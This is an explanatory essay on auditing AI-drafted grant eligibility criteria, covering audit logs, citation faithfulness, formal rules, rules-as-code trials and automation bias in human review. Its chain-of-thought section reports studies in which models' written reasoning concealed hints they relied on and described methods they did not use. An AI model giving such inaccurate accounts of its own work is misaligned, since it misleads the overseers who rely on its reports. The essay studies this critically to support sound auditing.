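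Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, built a logging tool on this principle, with entries that run from the source document through retrieval and model output to human sign-off. He edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 tests, and the tool detected every alteration. Detection follows from the mathematics, so the tests mainly checked the program for bugs. Each entry took about 22 millionths of a second to record, so computing time is a poor reason not to keep such a log.

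One serious gap remains because someone who controls the storage can change an entry and then recompute the entire chain so that it looks valid. Nakrani proposes, as future work, registering the latest hash with an independent timestamping service. A rewritten log would then end in a hash that the service never received.

An outside timestamp also proves that an entry existed by a certain date. That could matter a good deal for C4, since courts are reluctant to accept reasons an agency supplies after its decision. A digital signature ties an entry to the holder of a secret key. It can show that the approving official's key signed the draft, but not that the official read it.

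These techniques protect the log from later changes but do not make its contents true. *LAAF* states that "a log records production without establishing correctness." If an official records a careful review that never took place, the chain will preserve the false entry, just as it will preserve "12 months" whether or not that figure is correct.

### Events and reasons

Suppose the agency's log is complete and genuine. It shows that the prompt contained section 7 and that the model then wrote "12 months". Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail of this kind establishes the order of events but not that one event caused another.

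A reviewer can ask the model why it chose 12 months, but the answer will be new text, generated in the same way as the draft. It will probably be a sensible answer about making claims promptly, while evidence of damage is fresh.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found components that do addition alongside something like a lookup table, which handles sums such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked the model for its method, it described the one taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. The sum was right and the description was plausible, but the description left out part of what the model had done.

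### Testing whether a citation is faithful

The same gap can exist between a criterion and its citation. If the model wrote "under 30,000" from its memory of other grant schemes and then cited section 4(1), the section fully supports the criterion, but the citation is unfaithful because the model did not use the section to write the criterion.

Khan and Bhuyan tested for this in September 2026 in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using a method from earlier work by Wallat and colleagues. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation. The researchers copy four words from one of those sentences into a passage it did not cite, then run the model again to see whether the citation moves.

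In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the experimenters added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

The study compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that follows instructions, with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The table gives the percentage of citations that moved to the altered passage.

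| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, although the rate for the original model on QAMPARI was closer to one in eleven. Without the added words, the original model cited the altered passage for the same statement only in a handful of answers that repeated a sentence. Training for correct answers brought no detectable improvement, and the only statistically significant difference was a slightly worse result for R-Search on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect changes of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed smaller ones.

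Some of the cases behind the one-in-seven figure may not be failures. Once the four words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it is arguably obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, and Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this was the case. The test also shows how easily a citation moves, not necessarily that the original citation was unfaithful, since the model may have used the Ledger article the first time. Conversely, a model that answers from memory and then carefully picks the best-matching passage might pass the test. An agency should take the result as good evidence that the problem exists, but not as an error rate for its own system, which will probably use a much larger model.

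van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a different small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other and measured whether it became more or less likely to open a citation bracket.

Much of the model's decision to cite depended on a shallow match, such as "Uganda" appearing in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. When the researchers amplified the components involved in citing, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and its answers hardly changed.

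Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model may produce its citations in parallel with its answer, and that auditors therefore cannot judge from the output alone whether a citation is faithful. Their evidence makes this plausible but does not settle it. They did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not see how far the two processes overlap. They also worked mainly with questions about single facts and one document at a time. If the finding carries over to drafting, a citation to section 4(2) might mean little more than that the criterion and the section both mention renting.

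### Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like better evidence than an explanation after the fact, because the model computes its answer partly from it. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for treating it as a faithful explanation:

- Causal relevance: changing a step would change the answer.
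- Causal dependence: the answer really comes from the steps.
- Completeness: the steps include every important influence.
- Soundness: each step follows properly from what came before.

Soundness doesn't fit well with the rest of the list, as the paper partly acknowledges, because a model's account of its reasoning could be faithful even if the reasoning is bad.

Researchers often test completeness with hints. They add a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, pick out the cases in which the model used it, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. When Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. The equivalent in drafting would be a model that takes a 12-month deadline from last year's scheme, which happens to be in the prompt, and then justifies the deadline by administrative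 efficiency without mentioning the scheme.

Developers have since replaced both models, and Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. They don't recommend discarding written reasoning. In their view, its value depends on how it fails. Reasoning that conceals a hint is actively misleading. If a model makes an arithmetic error in its steps and corrects it without saying so, the answer may be right even though the steps are wrong. Reasoning that leaves out a shortcut is incomplete but can still help someone who verifies it. An auditor often can't tell from a single log which of these has happened, so it is sensible to treat the reasoning as leads to check.

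### Editing the prompt to find a cause

An auditor can follow up such a lead by experiment. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds odd behaviour in a model, changes one thing in the prompt and compares 30 responses before and after. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although "max" did not set the highest number the code could return. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses. A complete investigation cost roughly one to two dollars.

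The home-repair agency could do the same with C2. It would run the saved prompt 30 times with section 4(2) cut off at the comma and 30 times with the whole sentence. If the exception is missing from 27 drafts in the first set and two in the second, the cut passage very probably caused the omission, and the agency should repair its search component. If the exception is missing from most drafts in both sets, something else caused the omission.

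Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. They gave another model a transcript and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. For now, an agency will probably learn more from rerunning an edited prompt than from buying such a tool.

One limit of this method is that an edit can change two things at once. Karvonen and colleagues also expect many of their system's written explanations to be partly wrong, so they rely on the measured outcomes. The method also requires the exact prompt, passages and settings, and a model that is still available. The best argument for detailed logs is therefore that they let someone test an explanation of a criterion, even though the logs rarely explain the criterion by themselves.

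### Does faithfulness matter to an audit?

A lawyer might object that what matters is whether the law supports a criterion, not how the drafter arrived at it. Human drafters often write a rule from experience and look for the authority afterwards, and nobody strikes out the rule for that reason. C1 matches section 4(1) whether the model took the figure of 30,000 from the statute or from its training data. Applicants need criteria that the law supports, and anyone can check for that support by reading the law.

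The lawyer is right about a draft that someone has checked in full, but few agencies will check everything. Suppose a model drafts 200 criteria and an auditor finds that the first 20 match their sources. If the model worked from the statute, the matches are some evidence that the other 180 are correct. If it wrote down what grant schemes usually require and added section numbers afterwards, the matches may show only that the statute follows common practice on those 20 points. The errors will then be concentrated where the statute departs from common practice, as section 7 does with its 24 months. In either case, checking a random sample would give a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but it would not help the auditor decide where to look next.

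Unfaithful citations can also cause trouble when the law changes. If the legislature raises the income ceiling to 32,000 and the agency reruns the model on the new text, a model that relies on memory may repeat 30,000 and still cite section 4(1).

The comparison with human drafters is also limited. A person who looks up section 7 afterwards and reads "24 months" can correct the draft. A model that adds a citation to a finished sentence can't do this unless the software makes it compare the sentence with the cited text and revise. Without that step, Khan and Bhuyan write, the audit passes even though the provenance is wrong.

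Reviewers should still check first whether each criterion is supported, because that determines whether it can be kept. Checking whether the record faithfully shows how the draft was produced is worth the extra effort when an agency cannot check every criterion or plans to use the same system again.

### Australia's auditability requirement

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released a technical standard for AI in government on 31 July 2025. Criterion 9, in *Statement 4*, requires agencies to "provide end-to-end auditability", meaning the ability to trace and inspect decisions and processes throughout an AI system's life.

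In its introduction to the standard, the Digital Transformation Agency says the standard covers generative AI, systems bought from outside suppliers and public tools such as ChatGPT, but not "automated decision-making". The standard would therefore cover a model that drafted the home-repair criteria, but perhaps not a simple program that applied them to each household.

The notes to Criterion 9 sensibly suggest keeping auditors independent and logging the system's version, any changes to it, who made them, on what authority and why. But the notes are not mandatory unless the standard specifies otherwise. They also concern changes to the AI system rather than to the text it produces, so they do not expressly cover an official who rewrites C3. The notes refer to "enabling or disabling" the capture of prompts and outputs, which leaves the choice to the agency. An agency that disabled it would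 struggle to trace any particular criterion. Criterion 11 mentions reproducibility, but this means similar performance on the same data, which would not recover a lost draft.

On 4 June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The addendum requires agencies to explain how such systems reach decisions and suggests, as one method, prompting a model to "think step-by-step" to capture its thinking process. Given the evidence that Barez and colleagues collect, an agency that does this should file the result as model output, not as a transcript of what drove the decision. The addendum also recommends capturing the prompts, inputs and outputs needed for record keeping, which an auditor would need to check the written reasoning.

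## Whether a criterion matches the law, and what formal rules can prove

An auditor who checks the home-repair criteria one citation at a time opens section 4(2) because C2 cites it and section 7 because C3 does, but she has no reason to open a section that no criterion cites. Suppose the statute also had a section 9 that gave disabled applicants extra time. If the drafting model left it out, every citation in the draft could be correct and the auditor would still never read section 9.

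### Tracing from the statute to the criteria

In reverse tracing, the auditor starts from the statute. She splits it into separate requirements and exceptions, then looks for the criterion that implements each one.

| Provision | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| s.4(1): households with an income under 30,000 qualify | C1 | Match |
| s.4(2), first part: renting households do not qualify | C2 | Covered, but C2 also shuts out households that neither own nor rent |
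| s.4(2), second part: exception for tenants responsible for repairs | none | Omission |
| s.7: 24 months to apply | C3 | Wrong number |

How she splits the statute strongly affects whether she notices a missing criterion. If she gives all of section 4(2) one row, she will probably tick off C2 and overlook that the exception has no criterion. Giving the exception its own row makes the omission obvious.

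Her list of provisions also has to be complete, and statutes often refer to other sections. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, collected the articles linked to 95 sets of Dutch permit rules. Following cross-references within the same act raised the number of articles from 316 to 343.

Reverse tracing can also miss a criterion. C4 does not appear in the table because no provision leads to it. The auditor finds it only by starting from the criteria, so she has to trace in both directions.

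### Errors, interpretations and policy choices

A criterion can go beyond the words of a statute without being wrong. But C3 is an error, because "24 months" cannot mean 12. Dropping the exception for tenants is also an error.

"Income" in section 4(1) could mean income before or after tax, and a household with 32,000 before tax and 27,000 after tax qualifies under only one of these readings. Section 7 does not specify whether the 24 months start when a pipe begins to leak or when someone notices the leak. C4, which puts older homes first, is a policy choice because the statute neither requires nor forbids it.

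A reviewer can look up the answer only when the problem is an error. For an interpretation, a reviewer can set out the possible readings, identify which one the criterion uses, and check whether a definition or court ruling settles the point. If neither does, two careful reviewers can disagree without either making a mistake, and someone with authority has to choose. For a policy choice such as C4, a reviewer can determine only whether the agency has the power to make it.

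People can disagree about whether a criterion is an error or an interpretation of the law. An official might defend C2 by arguing that a home-repair grant is meant for owners. That is a weak argument for excluding a household living rent-free in a relative's house, because section 4 contains no such limit. It is no argument for excluding the tenant with the damaged roof, whom the exception expressly covers.

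In some legal systems, failing to name the power behind a rule is itself an error. The German constitution requires each government regulation to cite the statutory provision that authorises it, and any part that the cited provision does not authorise is void. Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, used language models to search for such parts. For example, they say a confidentiality rule in the Occupational Diseases Regulation, amended in July 2026, may be void because the government did not cite the power it needed. If C4 appeared in a German regulation, the auditor would have to check whether the provisions cited there authorised it.

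### Section 4(2) as a formal rule

A formal rule is a criterion written in logic or code that a program applies the same way every time. To write one, the agency first turns the clause into facts that are either true or false of each household:

- O: the household owns the home
- R: the household rents the home
- L: the lease makes the household responsible for repairs

With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the test of who may apply looks like this:

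- C2 as drafted: O
- C2 with the exception restored: O ∨ (R ∧ L)
- Section 4(2): ¬R ∨ L

The last line means that the household does not rent, or its lease makes it responsible for repairs.

| Household | C2 as drafted | C2 with the exception | Section 4(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the home | pass | pass | pass |
| Rents; landlord responsible for repairs | fail | fail | fail |
| Rents; household responsible for repairs | fail | pass | pass |
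| Lives rent-free in a relative's house | fail | fail | pass |

The two versions of C2 differ only when ¬O ∧ R ∧ L is true, which describes the tenant with the storm-damaged roof. Restoring the exception admits her but still excludes the rent-free household, so an official who noticed only the lost exception would have left one error uncorrected.

### What a solver and test cases can find

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none. The most useful type here is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles numbers as well as true-or-false facts. If the agency gives it C2 and section 4(2) and asks for a household for which they give different results, it will return a tenant responsible for repairs or a household living rent-free. A person can check four kinds of household by hand, but 30 true-or-false facts allow more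 than a billion combinations.

The solver might also return a household that both owns and rents its home. The agency could add a rule to exclude this case, but some households in shared-ownership schemes do own part of their home and pay rent on the rest. Someone then has to decide how section 4(2) treats these households, which nobody had to do while the rule was still prose.

Other solver checks compare the criteria only with each other:

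- **Contradictions.** If the agency adds "tenants responsible for repairs qualify" but leaves C2 in place, one rule admits such a tenant and another refuses her.
- **Gaps.** If the rules cover owners and both kinds of tenant, they give no answer for a household living rent-free.
- **Unreachable conditions.** If a new rule demands photographs from anyone who applies between 12 and 24 months after the damage, nobody will ever reach it, because C3 has already refused them all.

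The model's original draft has none of these faults. C1, C2 and C3 give every household a single answer, and a 12-month deadline is as logically consistent as a 24-month one. The draft would pass all three checks even though two of its criteria are wrong. To find the errors, the agency has to compare the draft with the law, either by encoding the law too, as with section 4(2) above, or by using test cases based on it.

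A test case pairs an applicant with the correct answer under the statute. Since the tenant's file fails two criteria, the agency should use cases that change one thing at a time. An owner who applies after 15 months tests only the deadline, and a responsible tenant who applies after three months tests only the exception. Incomes of 29,999 and 30,000 test whether the code handles "under" correctly.

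Someone has to work out the expected answers from the full statute. If the tester uses the same copy of section 4(2), which was cut off at the comma, the expected answer for the tenant will be a refusal, and the faulty rule will pass.

### What the program guarantees

Once the agency has encoded its rules, the program will always produce the outcome that those rules imply for a given set of facts. This does not show that the encoding matches the law. If the encoding contains C3, the program will refuse every household that applies in month 13.

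*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes three steps: finding the legal text, turning it into formal rules and executing those rules. It offers a guarantee only for the execution step, and says that "deterministic execution of incorrectly formalised rules produces incorrect but deterministic results."

The guarantee doesn't cover the facts either. If a lease makes the tenant responsible for "minor repairs", a caseworker still has to decide whether L is true. C4 is also easy to encode, since a program can sort houses by year without error. The resulting code looks just like code that carries out a statutory duty, so the agency should label it as a policy choice.

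### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) is the best-known early attempt to run a statute as a program. It translates much of the 1981 act into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. For example, x is a British citizen if x was born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect and had a parent who was a citizen or settled there.

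To handle exceptions, they wrote a separate rule defining who is "prevented by" a later subsection and added "not prevented" to the main rule. The program treats a person as not prevented unless it can prove otherwise. This works if the program contains every exception and every relevant fact. In the home-repair scheme, though, a program that treats anything unproven as false would refuse a tenant whose file did not mention repairs.

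The same assumption produced the wrong result for abandoned babies. The act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as a citizen unless someone shows the contrary. In one natural encoding, the program could not prove that a baby with unknown parents had a qualifying parent, so it treated the baby as having none and withheld citizenship. The team had to write the rule differently.

Later sections also repeatedly required changes to earlier rules. Section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, so "parent of" had to become "parent of, on a given date" in every rule that used it. A reviewer who compared only section 1 with its encoding would have found nothing wrong.

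Some of the encoded rules were interpretations of the act. For example, the act does not state when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. The team thought the wording suggested the date of birth but used the date of discovery, because nobody would know exactly when the baby was born. The program left vague terms such as "good character" for the user to judge, so it could conclude only that Peter was a citizen if he was of good character.

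Encoding the act also revealed that it makes no provision for an abandoned baby whose parents later turn up and do not qualify. The chance of finding such gaps is a good reason to encode a rule before adopting it. But Sergot and colleagues acknowledged that there is no rigorous way to justify the encoded rules, and that people have to arrive at them by trial and error.

### Government trials of rules as code

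Governments now call this approach "rules as code" or "law as code". According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand and Denmark both started in 2018, New Zealand with its Better Rules programme and Denmark with a requirement that new laws be "digital-ready". France's public finance administration has encoded parts of the country's tax law. Most projects are still pilots and focus on prescriptive rules, such as those for benefit eligibility.

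Hesse (2026) reports in *Gesetze als Programmcode* that Germany plans a three-year trial from early 2027. Software could decide cases with clear rules, and people would still decide those that call for discretion. The state of Thuringia has been testing a combination of encoded rules and AI on building permits since October 2025. The ministry reports that the system has successfully checked several dozen applications, but without an error rate this is weak evidence of accuracy.

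Researchers at Georgetown University published more detailed results in the Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*. Between June 2024 and early 2025, they tested how well language models could turn the rules for food assistance (SNAP) and public health insurance (Medicaid) into code, using policies from seven US states.

In one experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of eligibility rules without access to the official documents. It got every state's income and asset limits wrong, but its answers on citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states, were all correct. C3 follows the same pattern.

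Giving the model the documents improved its accuracy. In a separate experiment with official documents, its summaries were generally accurate but often incomplete. The model also gave unreliable results without the template, which the researchers had to write by hand. The model looks for what the template specifies, so an exception that the template's author forgot will probably be missing from the output too.

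The team then tried three prompting methods for generating software. The best method produced code with partly correct results, and the other two produced incorrect results.

Graus tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, against rules in live use. The Dutch government runs a website where people check whether a project needs a permit, and its staff had built the website's decision tables by hand. One table covers the duty to notify the authorities about a wind turbine, which applies if the turbine generates electricity and has a rotor wider than two metres, unless it stands in the North Sea or belongs to a wind farm of three or more turbines.

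The tables GPT-5.1 wrote from the legal text gave the same outcome as the official ones in 51–53% of test scenarios on average. Giving the model a list of the facts to use and the possible outcomes made its tables 37–54% more similar in structure to the official ones, but similar tables could still give different outcomes. A reviewer who compares two versions by eye can be badly misled, so they should also run test cases.

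A newer model would probably score higher, particularly because Graus had switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning. The scoring also treated the official tables as correct, so a different but reasonable reading counted as wrong.

### Turning policy documents into rules

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that converts policy documents into structured rules. The system divides a document into paragraphs and picks out passages likely to contain a duty or prohibition. A language model then fills in a form for each rule, with fields such as who must act, the conditions and any exceptions. A second model checks for faults and a third makes small repairs. A solver can search for rules that require and forbid the same thing, and a final step merges duplicates.

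For comparison, two people independently marked the passages that contained rules and filled in the same fields, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

| Document | Human-marked passages covered | Similarity of the fields (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 55% | 0.24 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US) | 71% | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health records) | 76% | 0.26 |
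| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 75% | 0.30 |

These figures don't support Datla and colleagues' description of the system's rules as closely matching the human ones. The system produced no rule for 45% of the marked passages in the EU AI Act, and the rules it did produce often differed in content from the human versions. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini with the fault-finding and repair steps covered 94% of passages, but field similarity was only 0.39.

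Even the coverage figure can overstate how much of the law the rules capture, because a passage counts as covered if the system draws at least one rule from it. By that measure, C2 would cover section 4(2) despite omitting its exception.

Some of the differences may be matters of interpretation, since the two trained readers also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule but only 0.63 on who had to follow it. A model can hardly be expected to match a single correct answer where trained readers disagree.

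Merging duplicates can also create omissions. The system extracted two duties from one article of the EU AI Act, one to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias, and one to record why sensitive data was necessary. It merged them into a single rule. The duties overlap, but a company could document that other data would not be enough without recording why it needed the sensitive data.

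The paper lists other recurring faults, including dropped qualifiers, nested exceptions and conditions that appear outside the extracted passage. The solver can't repair these because it checks for contradictions, and a rule that is missing its exception doesn't create one.

Datla and colleagues also added three of the health-privacy rules to an AI assistant. Across 60 prompts, violations fell from 34% to 5%. But the model that judged the responses compared them with the extracted rules, so the result shows only that the assistant followed those rules better, not that the rules match the privacy regulation.

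### Exception chains and silent model changes

Simpson and colleagues studied language models that read the legal text and decide each case themselves, rather than writing rules. The study compared several models with the company's own system, in which a language model drafts formal rules and an SMT solver applies them. For the main comparison, however, the team used rules that people had written.

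The 225 scenarios covered two requirements for British citizenship, an invented statute on spacecraft crews and invented insurance wording based on real construction policies. The spacecraft statute has a chain of exceptions. A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt in every case. As a formula, a pilot passes if:

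(aged 60 or over ∧ ¬orbital) ∨ 1,000 hours ∨ (500 hours ∧ licence)

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore passes. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 refused this applicant in all three runs, apparently treating the experience exemption as if it depended on age.

Opus gave the wrong answer in seven of the 68 spacecraft scenarios. The researchers reran each of these ten times and got no correct answers in 70 attempts. If the chance of a correct answer were p, the chance of 70 failures in a row would be (1 − p)⁷⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 4.2%. The errors were stable, so a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped.

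A prompt that told Opus to consider each exemption separately reduced wrongful refusals from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals. Overall accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

In April the team repeated the tests with the same prompts and software. Opus now got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. GPT-5.4's score on the insurance scenarios rose from 96.6% in March to 100%, under the same model name and with no announced change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct spacecraft answers to 60.

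The GPT-5.4 result is weaker evidence of a silent change than it sounds, because 96.6% means two errors in 58 scenarios, which could be due to chance. The Opus result is much more convincing, since errors that had persisted through 70 attempts mostly disappeared within weeks. A fault in the test software is another possible explanation. The team had corrected one earlier result for that reason and withdrawn another that it could not reproduce.

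Aethis's system matched the expected answers in all 225 scenarios, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the rules it executed also defined the correct answers. An immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship scenarios. The insurance scenarios came from an author who is not a lawyer, and no construction-insurance specialist reviewed them. All three authors work for Aethis, which is deploying the system in a UK immigration pilot. They have published the scenarios and test software, so others can repeat the comparison.

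The strongest models also made no errors on the two citizenship requirements, the only parts of the benchmark based on real legislation. The study is therefore good evidence that the models of early 2026 had trouble with long chains of exceptions, but poor evidence of how often a benefits office would encounter the problem.

In a further test on 949 outside legal questions, a language model extracted the facts and the solver then applied the rules. Together they answered 94.8% of the questions correctly. The solver applies its rules exactly, so the 49 errors must have come from the extracted facts, the encoded rules or disputed answers in the test.

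The finding on silent change still matters to an agency choosing between the two designs. If a model decides every application, its test results from March may no longer hold in April. If the agency uses a model once to write the code and then freezes it, a later change to the model cannot affect decisions until someone redrafts the rules. Simpson and colleagues leave open the possibility that a changed model would then write incorrect rules that happen to pass every test.

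Their system also links each decision to the rule behind it, the clause the rule cites and a quotation from the law. A language model supplies the citations and a program checks that they exist. If a citation is missing or invalid, the program picks the passage with the closest meaning, which may be the wrong one.

Such a chain would lead the tenant from her refusal to C2 and then to section 4(2), where she could find the exception if the quotation ran past the comma. If the exception were in section 9 instead, the chain would not lead her there, because no rule would cite that section. The agency should therefore publish its reverse-tracing table with the code, so that applicants can also start from the law and see which provisions the rules leave out.

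## Human review and its cost

Someone has to build the reverse-tracing table, work out the expected answers for the test cases and decide what section 4(2) means for a household living rent-free. An official's review verifies the draft only if the official had enough time, could tell a correct criterion from a wrong one, formed a view independently of the draft and was free to reject it. The approval form for the home-repair criteria would carry the same signature if none of these conditions were met. Agencies often offer the review itself as assurance that someone has verified the draft.

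### The US Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation (DOT) showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could write regulations. The news organisation ProPublica revealed the plan on 26 January 2026, using department records and interviews with six employees. Its account of the demonstration relies on the memories of staff, some of whom were alarmed by the idea. The remarks by the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, come from meeting notes.

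The presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation and that staff could do the rest. Zerzan told a meeting in January that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, although writing and revising a complex regulation can take months or years. One employee came away thinking that the job would be to "proofread this machine product".

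For the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini. It produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces and explains a planned rule. The draft gave reasons for a rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Proofreading is poorly suited to catching that kind of omission.

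ProPublica's account gives no measurement to support the 80% to 90% figure. If it refers to the number of words, it could be accurate and still be a poor measure of the work, since the remaining words may contain the distance, weight limit or deadline that people will argue over.

The department's case for the plan was speed. A safety rule that arrives two years late allows accidents that it might have prevented. Much of the explanatory text in a rule is also laborious to write, and the presenter dismissed most of it as "word salad". Zerzan said that the department did not need a perfect rule, or even a very good one: "We want good enough." Zerzan also said, "We're flooding the zone." "Good enough" would be a reasonable standard for minor changes, such as updating the address on a form, but the quoted remarks do not limit it to such cases.

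Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules, and warned that people would get hurt. Public Citizen made a similar argument about fabricated information in safety rules. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it would make sense to try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

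In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) raises the legal objection that courts read the "word salad" explanations closely and can strike down a rule for factual or logical errors in them. An agency must also consider the relevant factors and respond to public comments. Ascher argues that merely proofreading a model's output may not satisfy these duties, but acknowledges that the argument is untested. On this view, the agency must confirm for itself that the reasoning is complete and reliable, which could take as much human judgement as an ordinary rulemaking.

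The plan may have been less advanced than it sounded. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI drafting across government, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one called it marketing. However, an employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule that had not yet been published.

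In July 2026 Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury said that AI was making the department's rulemaking faster and more effective, according to Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026). His examples were digesting tens of thousands of public comments and reviewing grant applications, neither of which is drafting a rule. The department uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment, according to an August Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Former federal officials warned in the report that courts might overturn actions associated with AI.

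The department then adopted an AI policy, dated 26 August 2026, although its effective date still reads "July XX". The policy requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final action document (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). This is a clear improvement on proofreading, but the policy does not define validation or require the employee to open the sources. Proposed rules, which Gemini was supposed to write, are arguably not "final" documents, so the requirement may not cover them.

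The policy also requires the department to delete prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must move any official records to a proper archive. On Zerzan's 30-day schedule, a prompt from the first day would be deleted about three weeks before the draft reached the White House, unless someone had recognised it as a record and saved it.

### Whether the reviewer had time

Ascher notes that final rules often run to hundreds of pages. At 500 words a page, a 300-page rule has 150,000 words. Reading it once without a break, at 250 words a minute, takes ten hours, not including time to consult statutes or studies. Gemini takes 20 minutes to write such a draft, which is too little time for anyone to review it.

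Timestamps can expose the most cursory reviews. An official who approved the four home-repair criteria after one minute did not compare them with the statute. But approval after two days doesn't establish that the review was careful, because the draft may have sat unread in an inbox.

A longer deadline won't necessarily produce a better review. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The study was small, and estimating cells is very different from reading law, so it is limited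 evidence about policy review.

### Whether the reviewer could tell right from wrong

The closest experiment to an official reading an AI draft comes from medicine. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 practising doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The doctors could edit each reply or start again. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits.

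These were qualified people working in their own field on short texts. A housing official with 400 criteria to approve has a harder job in some ways, but has the advantage of a statute to compare with the draft.

Training in AI does not reliably protect reviewers from AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. All the doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no inserted errors.

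Knowing the subject helps more, but only up to a point. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

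When the suggestions were good, the two groups performed almost identically. An agency that tests its reviewers only on sound drafts therefore could not tell which of them would be able to correct a bad one.

This matters for the Transportation Department, whose workforce of 57,000 had shrunk by almost 4,000 by early 2026, a year into President Trump's second term. The loss included more than 100 attorneys, according to federal data cited by ProPublica. Speakers at an event covered by Government Executive (2025) raised the same concern about government as a whole. One described an official who relies on a system's answer because it sounds confident. Officials who could have written the rule themselves are often the best able to resist that temptation.

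### Whether the reviewer looked independently of the draft

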